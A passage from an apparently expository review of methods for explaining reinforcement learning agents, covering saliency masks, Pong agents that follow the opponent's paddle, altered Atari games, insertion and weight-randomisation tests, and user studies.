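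Removing single objects that the mask highlighted gives more direct evidence. In one Super Mario Bros. frame, Mario moves left near a Piranha Plant but jumps right when the plant is removed. In Seaquest, the agent stops firing when a shark is removed. These examples show that the objects affected the agent's choice, but Zuo and colleagues picked the examples by hand. A count over many frames would show how often removing a highlighted object changes the agent's action.

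Sixty-three people also looked at nine masked frames, and over 89% of them found the masks helpful. They answered yes or no and didn't have to predict what the agent would do, so the result shows only that the masks look reasonable to people.

### Preserving the reward instead of the action

SSINet and VisionMask both assume that the agent's action is the right thing to preserve. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that action matching explains how a network turns inputs into outputs, but not what the agent is trying to achieve. Matching outputs makes sense for a classifier, but an agent's actions are only a means of collecting reward. Three of SSINet's developers, including Shi and Huang, also worked on this paper.

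Their first example is a car that must avoid oncoming traffic. Steering left by 0.12 or by 0.15 avoids the collision equally well and earns the same reward. A mask that must preserve the exact steering angle may have to include details that make no difference to safety.

In Yang and colleagues' second example, one agent must catch a ball and another must avoid one. Both move right in the same situation, the first to reach the middle ball and the second to get away from the left one. Yang and colleagues expect action matching to give the same explanation for both, but this doesn't follow, because the agents have different networks. Hiding the middle ball should change the first agent's move but not the second's, and a mask fitted to each network could show the difference.

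Reward consistency requires the masked agent to earn the same reward as the original, whatever its exact action. Yang and colleagues use the same kind of mask network as SSINet and give it a score for each state:

$$\tilde r(s) = -\Big(R\big(s, \pi(s)\big) - R\big(s, \pi(m(s)\odot s)\big)\Big)^2.$$

Here $R(s, a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The score is zero if both actions earn the same reward and negative otherwise. The complete objective subtracts a penalty for the mask's size:

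$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[\tilde r(s)\big] - \alpha\,\lVert m(s)\rVert_1.$$

Ordinary gradient training can't maximise this, because the reward comes from the environment, whose hidden rules can't be differentiated. Yang and colleagues therefore treat mask-making as a separate reinforcement learning problem, a method they call RL-in-RL. The mask network tries different masks, receives $\tilde r$ as its reward and gradually improves. The comparison is only fair if both actions are taken from the same state, so each training episode lasts one step and the environment then resets.

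### Returns on three Atari games

Yang and colleagues first compared the average return of policies that could see only the masked pixels, over five random seeds.

| Game | Reward consistency | Action matching (SSINet) | Blur maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,802.43 | 2,755.42 | 1,741.10 | 819.92 |
| Seaquest | 2,560.77 | 2,356.67 | 1,830.00 | 836.00 |
| Space Invaders | 738.46 | 740.45 | 562.92 | 297.73 |

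Both kinds of trained mask did much better than the older maps, and Yang and colleagues describe the two as comparable. Reward consistency was ahead by about 9% in Seaquest and 2% in Enduro, and slightly behind in Space Invaders.

All nine figures for the other methods are identical to those Shi and colleagues published in 2020, so the comparison probably combines results from two sets of experiments. Shi and colleagues also describe their figures as the returns of policies that learned to play seeing only the pixels the mask left visible. If that is what the table measures, it shows how useful those pixels are to a new learner, but the original agent might have relied on something else.

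A method meant to preserve the reward should also be judged by how close its return is to the original agent's, which the table doesn't include. In Seaquest, a return of 2,560.77 is closer than action matching's 2,356.67 only if the unmasked agent earned more than about 2,459. If it earned less, action matching preserved the return better.

### The yellow line

The two principles gave clearly different masks in Duckietown, where the road has a white line on each side and a yellow line in the middle. Action matching highlighted all three lines, while reward consistency mostly highlighted the right white line and switched to the left one when no other line was visible. The road's width is constant, so the position of the right line is enough to work out where the others are.

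Yang and colleagues then removed one line at a time and let the original agent drive, averaging its return over 100 random seeds. The return stayed about the same without the dashed yellow centre line, which Shi and colleagues had counted as a "true" feature. It dropped slightly without the left white line and sharply without the right one. Reward consistency had therefore identified the line that the agent most needed to drive well.

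Yang and colleagues next trained a new agent on a road with no yellow line. When they applied action matching to this agent, the mask still highlighted the yellow line. They take this as proof that the highlighting is spurious, because the agent could not have learned to use a line it had never seen.

Another plausible explanation is that a network that has learned to detect white lines also responds to a yellow one when it first appears. If the line changed the new agent's steering, the mask correctly included it, even though the agent had never learned what the line meant. Measuring the agent's steering with and without the line would show whether it did. The test with removed lines measured the return, which can stay the same while the steering changes.

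Yang and colleagues ruled out the training method as the cause of the bright yellow line. They trained another mask by reinforcement learning, as in RL-in-RL, but rewarded it for preserving the action, and the yellow line was bright again. They also compared the agent's actions with and without the action-matching mask on different roads. The difference was larger on roads without the yellow line and smaller on roads with two extra yellow lines. They suggest that the line helps determine the car's exact position, which the mask network needs to reproduce the exact action.

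So the yellow line appears to be unnecessary for earning reward but useful for matching the agent's actions. Whether an explanation should highlight it depends on the question. Reward consistency suits an engineer who wants to know which markings the car needs to earn reward, but explaining why the car steered by 0.12 instead of 0.15 requires the features that affect the steering, even if they don't affect the reward. Beechey and colleagues draw much the same distinction between explaining an agent's behaviour and explaining its outcome.

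Yang and colleagues concede that features found by action matching help people predict an agent's actions. They compare the features found by reward consistency to a "safety boundary", the things that must be present for the agent to perform as expected. They hope the two principles can complement each other.

### When an empty mask preserves the reward

One-step reward consistency has a serious difficulty that Yang and colleagues don't analyse, although it follows directly from their objective. Suppose that the ball in Pong is still far from the paddle. Whatever the agent does now, its immediate reward is 0. Every mask then gets a perfect score of $\tilde r = 0$, and the objective reduces to

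$$J = -\alpha\,\lVert m(s)\rVert_1.$$

The best mask is the one with the smallest size, which is completely empty. It preserves the reward perfectly and explains nothing.

In many games, most steps give no reward. Yang and colleagues report that the reward is non-zero in only 1.36% of steps in Pong, 3.59% in Space Invaders and 4.37% in Breakout. Even these steps may not help much, because the reward often results from an earlier action. When a shot hits an invader, for example, the player's move at that step doesn't affect whether it hits.

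Yet the published masks for these games aren't empty. In Breakout they highlight the ball and the paddle, and Yang and colleagues cite such masks as evidence that the method copes with rare rewards. The one-step objective can't explain why the ball stays visible in most frames. A single network produces all the masks, so it may carry over what it learned from the few informative states. It also starts with the agent's own image-processing layers, so some of the highlighting may reflect what those layers already respond to. Comparing the masks with those of a decoder trained on the size penalty alone would help separate these two explanations.

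This problem is milder in Duckietown, because the agent gets a reward for its speed and lane position at every step. This may be why the clearest results for reward consistency come from driving.

Yang and colleagues also offer a version that looks $K$ steps ahead. The agent takes one action based on the masked frame and then continues with a full view of the screen. The score compares the discounted rewards over those $K$ steps with what the agent would have earned without the mask:

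$$\tilde r^K = -\left(\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} - \sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma^i r'_{t+i}\right)^2,$$

where $r'$ stands for the rewards after the masked action. This allows later rewards to count, so an empty mask no longer passes automatically. With $K = 10$ in Duckietown, the mask still highlighted the white lines but extended further up the road.

Ten steps would often be too few in Atari. By Yang and colleagues' figures, a non-zero reward arrives about every 73 steps in Pong, 28 in Space Invaders and 23 in Breakout. A larger $K$ would cover these gaps but wouldn't remove the difficulty entirely, because only the first action depends on the mask. For example, the ball might be 20 steps from the paddle's side when the paddle needs 8 steps to get into position. If an empty mask makes the agent move the wrong way once, the agent can see again on the next step and still has time to return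 the ball. The reward is the same, so the empty mask passes for any $K$ up to the return. The masked action affects the result only when there is no time left to recover.

Keeping the mask in place for several steps would make it harder to recover from what it leaves out. Masks could also be trained to preserve Q values, which can differ between actions even when none of them earns an immediate reward. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains some masks based on rewards and others based on Q values for Ms. Pac-Man, with separate masks for ghosts, energy pills and dots.

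*RICE* (2024) describes StateMask, a related method that masks time steps instead of pixels. At each step, a mask network either keeps the agent's action or replaces it with a random one, and it is trained to leave the final reward unchanged. The important steps are those where the network has to keep the agent's action. In Pong, these should include the last moments before the ball arrives, when a pixel mask is also most useful for explaining the action.

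## Testing whether an explanation reflects the agent's reasons

In Atari Pong, the built-in opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. There are therefore two simple ways to describe how a trained agent plays: it moves its own paddle towards the height of the ball, or towards the height of the opponent's paddle. As surrogates, these two rules predict almost the same actions. (Heights in the table are in pixels from the top of the screen, so a smaller number is higher up.)

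| Situation | Agent's paddle | Ball | Opponent's paddle | Ball rule | Opponent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal play | 120 | 80 | 84 | Up | Up |
| Normal play | 60 | 150 | 147 | Down | Down |
| Normal play, paddle nearly in place | 100 | 98 | 102 | Up | Down |
| Opponent held still | 100 | 150 | 60 | Down | Up |

Wherever the rules predict the same action, they are right or wrong together. Their agreement with the agent therefore can't differ by more than the share of states in which their predictions differ:

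$$\big|L(\hat f_{\text{ball}}) - L(\hat f_{\text{opp}})\big| \;\le\; \Pr\big[\hat f_{\text{ball}}(s) \neq \hat f_{\text{opp}}(s)\big].$$

If the predictions differ in 2% of states and the ball rule has 92% agreement, the opponent rule must score between 90% and 94%. A gap that small could easily be noise. Comparing the rules only on the states where they differ would reveal little in normal play, because most of those states resemble the third row, where the paddle is nearly in place and either move is harmless. The last row is far more informative. If an experimenter holds the opponent's paddle still while the ball moves away from it, the rules predict opposite moves, and the agent can match only one.

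### Pong agents that follow the opponent

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found this problem while reading a decision tree. Their agents, called SCoBots, receive a list of objects instead of pixels. Fixed functions compute relations between the objects, such as distance and speed, and a small network learns to choose actions from them. VIPER then turns the network into a tree. In one Pong state, the tree's choice of move depended mainly on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the ball's position had little effect.

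The team then measured how closely the opponent tracks the ball. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996. Predicting the ball's height from the paddle's therefore gives a typical error of $\sqrt{1 - 0.996^2}$, or about 9%, of the standard deviation of the ball's height. If the ball's height is spread evenly over the 156 pixels in which a paddle can move, that standard deviation is 45 pixels and the typical error is about 4 pixels. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels high, so an agent that copied the opponent's height would usually hit the ball. The opponent's paddle may also be a more reliable guide than the ball itself, because the ball flickers on the screen.

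Delfosse and colleagues tested their suspicion by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the SCoBots and ordinary pixel-based agents fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps of the pixel-based agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as if the agents were aiming their shots past the opponent. The maps may have been accurate, if the networks responded to all three objects. But they didn't show how the agents used each object, so a viewer would naturally have drawn the wrong conclusion.

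The SCoBots were easy to repair. The team removed the opponent and a few other inputs from the object list and trained again, and the new agents could play whether the opponent was visible or hidden. In the ordinary game, they averaged 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for the unrepaired version, so the problem could not be detected from the ordinary score.

### An opponent that stands still

An agent might fail when the opponent's paddle is hidden because a Pong screen with only one paddle is unlike anything in training, whether or not it relies on the opponent's position. A smaller change is to leave the paddle visible but stop it moving. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced this version as part of a collection of altered Atari games. The software makes the change by editing individual bytes of the console's memory. It checks the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever the ball is heading towards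 the agent, keeps resetting the opponent's height to its previous value.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tried this on six kinds of agent and on people. C51, i-DQN and M-DQN are later versions of DQN, while PPO and IMPALA are actor-critic methods. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

| Player | Normal Pong | Opponent stands still |
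|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

Five of the six kinds of agent went from winning to losing badly. IMPALA's two scores barely differed, and their confidence intervals overlap. So an explanation that is right for one Pong agent can be wrong for another, even though both win the normal game.

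Blüml and colleagues chose altered games that should be no harder than the originals, because an agent might fail at a harder game only because of the added difficulty. To check that the altered games were no harder, they had 128 people each practise one of 15 games for at least ten minutes, play it for 15 minutes and then play an altered version for another 15. People did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the alteration stops all the cars. People's average rose from 17.7 crossings to 35.8, while DQN's score fell from 27 to 0.

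The human results are weaker evidence than they look, because everyone played the altered version last and may have improved with practice. In Pong, people's scores also started so close to the minimum that they had little room to fall. Even so, an opponent that stands still seems unlikely to make Pong harder.

A drop in score also isn't enough to identify its cause. In Kangaroo, the player is meant to climb to a captured joey, but punching monkeys earns more points. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and other dangers, DQN's score fell from 9,669 to 19. The agent had learned what its reward encouraged, and the change removed that source of points. In Pong, too, an agent might play badly because a motionless opponent confuses it in some general way. Recording where the agent moves its paddle would be a better test. If the paddle goes to the height of the motionless opponent, the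 opponent rule is right, and if it moves at random, neither rule is.

Altering the game tests an explanation best when researchers first derive a definite prediction from the explanation. Atrey and colleagues did this when they shifted the bricks in Breakout, as did Yang and colleagues when they removed road markings in a driving simulator. The method also requires someone to think of the right alteration. Researchers had used Pong for about a decade before Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent, an idea they got from a readable tree.

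### Revealing the pixels in order of importance

The insertion and deletion tests that Zuo and colleagues used for VisionMask need no such insight, so a program can run them on thousands of frames. The insertion score is the area under the curve of the network's output as the pixels appear, which for a Q value can be written as

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{Q(s_k, a)}{Q(s, a)},$$

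where $a$ is the action that the agent chose on the full frame and $s_k$ is the partly covered frame after $k$ of the $n$ steps. Suppose that there are four steps. If the ratio goes 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1, the score is 0.93. If it goes 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1, the score is 0.4.

Huber and colleagues used the insertion test to compare five methods that alter the input: occlusion, the blur method, SARFA, LIME and RISE. They trained DQNs on four games, choosing two that DQN plays well (Breakout and Space Invaders) and two that it plays badly (Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite), and took 1,000 states from each game. They left out the deletion test because it is too similar to how these methods compute their scores.

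The test had four versions. The covered pixels were either black or random noise, and the output was either the Q value, which mostly reflects how good the situation is, or the advantage, which reflects how good the action is. The table shows the best method for each version, with the score of a random saliency map in brackets.

| Game | Q value, black | Advantage, black | Q value, noise | Advantage, noise |
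|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) |
| Space Invaders | LIME 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) | None beat the random map (0.89) |
| Frostbite | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | None beat the random map (0.40) |
| Breakout | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) |

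No method was best overall. Huber and colleagues recommend SARFA for explaining the choice of action and occlusion or RISE for explaining the value of the situation. This fits SARFA's design, which filters out whatever helps every action equally. None of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the game's score display, while maps from the other methods regularly did.

SARFA's advantage depends on what covers the pixels, though. In the first round, occlusion and SARFA painted parts of the frame black to compute their scores. They did well when the test also used black and poorly when it used noise. Huber and colleagues then repeated the test with grey occlusion, changing only the shade of the patch. In Ms. Pac-Man, occlusion's Q-value score rose from 0.54 to 2.98 when the test used noise and fell from 3.08 to 0.32 when it used black. SARFA showed the same pattern when it used a blur instead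 of black. A method's score therefore depends largely on whether it alters the frame in a similar way to the test.

Many of the winning scores are also oddly high. A score of 1 means that, on average, the partly covered frames had the same Q value as the full frame. Occlusion scored 5.65 in Frostbite, so mostly black frames had, on average, more than five times the Q value of the full frame. The formula counts this as a success, but a map that uncovered the agent's reasons should bring the Q value back to its original level and keep it there, so penalising overshooting would make more sense.

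In principle, the insertion test could have caught the Pong shortcut if a map ranked the ball first and the opponent's paddle last. The output of an agent that follows the opponent would then stay low until that paddle appeared. But the maps that Delfosse and colleagues describe highlighted the ball and both paddles. Together, these cover fewer than 84 pixels of a shrunken Pong frame, and Huber and colleagues uncovered 84 pixels at each step. The first step could therefore reveal all three objects, and the map would score well without anyone learning which one the agent follows.

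The ranking also differs from the results of other tests. Occlusion usually gave the best agreement in Chen and colleagues' vote, and SARFA came last in five of Zuo and colleagues' six comparisons of how often a masked agent keeps its action. These tests used different agents and evaluated the scores differently, so a good result in one does not reliably predict a good result in the others.

### Randomising the network's weights

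If a saliency map stays the same when random numbers replace the agent's trained weights, it can't be explaining what the agent learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues used this idea to test saliency maps for image classifiers in 2018, and found that some gradient-based maps depended surprisingly little on the trained weights.

Huber and colleagues applied the test to their Atari agents. They randomised the output layer, made a new map, then randomised the next layer as well, and so on down to the first. They measured each map's similarity to the original by the rank order of the pixels, the local structure of the image, and the direction of its edges. They also compared each map with an inverted copy of the original and kept the higher similarity, because a map with all its signs flipped still has the same pattern.

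Most of the maps changed a great deal, as they should. But the blur method's maps still looked much like the originals after the team randomised the output layer, which has the most direct influence on the agent's choice. Replacing the blur with black made little difference, but scoring each pixel by its effect on the chosen action alone, instead of on all actions together, made the maps far more dependent on the output layer.

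A short calculation suggests why. Let $\delta$ be the change in the network's last hidden layer when a patch is blurred, and let $W$ be the weights that turn this layer into $K$ outputs. The blur method's score for the patch is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W\delta \rVert^2$. If the entries of $W$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W\delta\rVert^2\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}K\sigma^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2.$$

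So even with random output weights, the map tends to be bright wherever the blur most disturbs the hidden layer, which is still trained. A score for the chosen action alone is $w_a \cdot \delta$, where $w_a$ is that action's row of $W$. Averaged over random weights, this score is zero for every patch, so there is no reason to expect the original pattern to remain. The randomisation test thus supports Puri and colleagues' criticism of the blur method with experimental evidence.

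The other exception was LIME, whose maps kept very similar edges. This is probably harmless, because LIME's patches depend on the frame, not the network, so their outlines remain even if all the scores change. LIME did well on the other two measures.

Weight randomisation can therefore wrongly fail a method, and it is also too easy to pass. A method that produced fresh random noise for every network would pass, because its maps would never resemble one another. The Pong maps could pass too, since the trained network's map may differ greatly from a random network's without showing how the agent uses the opponent. Huber and colleagues accordingly use the test to identify methods that don't work, and rely on insertion to compare the rest.

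Chen and colleagues' untrained Pac-Man network can serve as the same kind of control for reconstructed actions. A decision tree needs a different interpretation, because it can legitimately learn to copy an untrained network if that network's behaviour is simple. Replacing the trained network with an untrained one should change the tests in the tree, but it needn't reduce how often the tree agrees with the network it copies.

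### Asking people to predict or judge the agent

An accurate explanation can still be useless to people, and only experiments with people can reveal that. Huber and colleagues warn that user studies alone may measure only how convincing saliency maps look, so tasks with a correct answer are better.

Greydanus and colleagues knew that one of their Breakout agents relied on a row of hint pixels, so they could check people's answers about that agent. They also asked the students who compared the agents what visual information each one mainly used. After watching plain video, 68% wrongly named the ball for the agent with the hint. After watching the same video with saliency maps, 68% named the hint pixels. For the control agent, the share who named the ball fell from 42% to 32%. Greydanus and colleagues think this happened because the maps showed the agent tracking the paddle and bricks too,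 but nobody knew the correct answer for the control agent, so the change could be an improvement or a mistake.

Prediction is another common task. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) asked people to judge whether object saliency maps matched a Pac-Man clip, to explain Pac-Man's behaviour and to predict its next move. In one case, 60% of those with the maps predicted that Pac-Man would keep going down to eat the pellets below. This figure has to be compared with predictions made from the game screen alone, because people could predict the same move just by seeing the pellets.

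In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2021), Tobias Huber, Katharina Weitz and colleagues added saliency maps to strategy summaries, which are short selections of clips meant to give an overview of how an agent plays. They tested the effects on people's understanding of Pac-Man agents, their trust and their satisfaction. The clips in a summary can show randomly sampled moments or moments that an algorithm rates as important, such as those where a wrong move would harm the agent most. Huber and colleagues later cited the study as a sign that simply showing people saliency maps may not be a suitable final explanation, even if the maps are useful as part of something larger.

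*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) kept the same random-sampling baseline but replaced the saliency maps with reward decomposition, which splits a Q value by type of reward. Participants judged which of two rewards an agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent. The experiments used Pac-Man and a driving task, with four conditions to separate the effect of the summary from that of the decomposition. Because a single random summary might be unusually good or bad, the researchers made five for Pac-Man and ten for driving. Saliency studies that show everyone the same few frames have the same problem.

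*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested counterfactual images, which show how a game screen would have to change for the agent to act differently. The study used three Pac-Man agents with deliberately different strategies. The agent that feared ghosts scored 944 points on average and survived for 6,490 steps, while the agent that chased blue ghosts scored 2,036 and survived for only 708. Participants had to identify what mattered to each agent and compare the agents' performance. The researchers could check the comparisons against the agents' real scores and survival times, so the result didn't depend on whether participants felt they understood the agents.

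Surrogates rarely appear in these studies. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) comes closer to a direct comparison. Its participants had to work out whether the agent in a small version of Pac-Man was hunting the ghost or eating food. They answered ten questions with explanations from Viper-D, apparently a version of VIPER, and ten with SSX, which shows strategic states to illustrate what the agent is trying to achieve. They found few of the SSX explanations unclear and rated them higher than Viper-D's. The SILVER study tested only whether people could read a tree.

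Even a well-designed prediction task can miss the Pong shortcut. Someone who believes the agent follows the ball will predict nearly every move correctly in normal play, for the same reason that the ball rule has high agreement. The task therefore needs to include questions about altered games, such as "If the opponent's paddle stopped moving, where would the agent go?" Readers of Delfosse and colleagues' tree could work out the answer, but people who had seen only a saliency map with three bright objects would have little to base an answer on.

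### Benchmarks that score explanations by their use

Huber and colleagues benchmark saliency maps. The only surrogate model they include is LIME, which is local, so their benchmark doesn't compare saliency maps with trees or programs that copy the whole policy. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) replaces pixel scores with a task in which people identify the agent's goal. This task suits a wider range of explanations.

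*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious benchmark, EvalXRL, which is still at the planning stage. A coding agent based on a large language model would receive a malfunctioning reinforcement learning agent, use an explanation method to find the fault, and then repair it. The benchmark would repeat this for many combinations of environment, fault and explanation method, and score each method by the reward that the repaired agents earn. Because the score depends only on this reward, the benchmark could compare surrogates directly with saliency maps.

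This standard is sensible because an explanation that leads to a successful repair has probably identified something real. The benchmark would need a control condition without any explanation, though, since a capable coding agent might find the fault by running its own experiments or retrain the agent without understanding what was wrong. It would also need altered games, because a repair can make little difference in the original game. When Delfosse and colleagues made this kind of repair by removing the opponent from the SCoBots' inputs, the score in normal Pong differed by 0.3 points, and the difference became obvious only when the opponent was invisible.

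The table sets the five kinds of test against the main ways in which an explanation can go wrong.

| Failure | Agreement in normal play | Altered game | Insertion or deletion | Weight randomisation | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation barely depends on what the network learned | No, unless compared with an untrained network | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| It names the ball when the agent follows the opponent's paddle | Hardly ever | Yes, if someone thinks to separate them | Sometimes, but not if the map highlights both | No | Only if the questions cover altered games |
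| It ranks irrelevant pixels above relevant ones | No | Only for the objects that change | Yes, but the result depends on the filler | No | No |
| A surrogate matches the agent only in familiar states | No | Yes | Does not apply | No | Only if the questions cover unfamiliar states |
| The explanation is accurate, but people misunderstand it | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the questions have correct answers |
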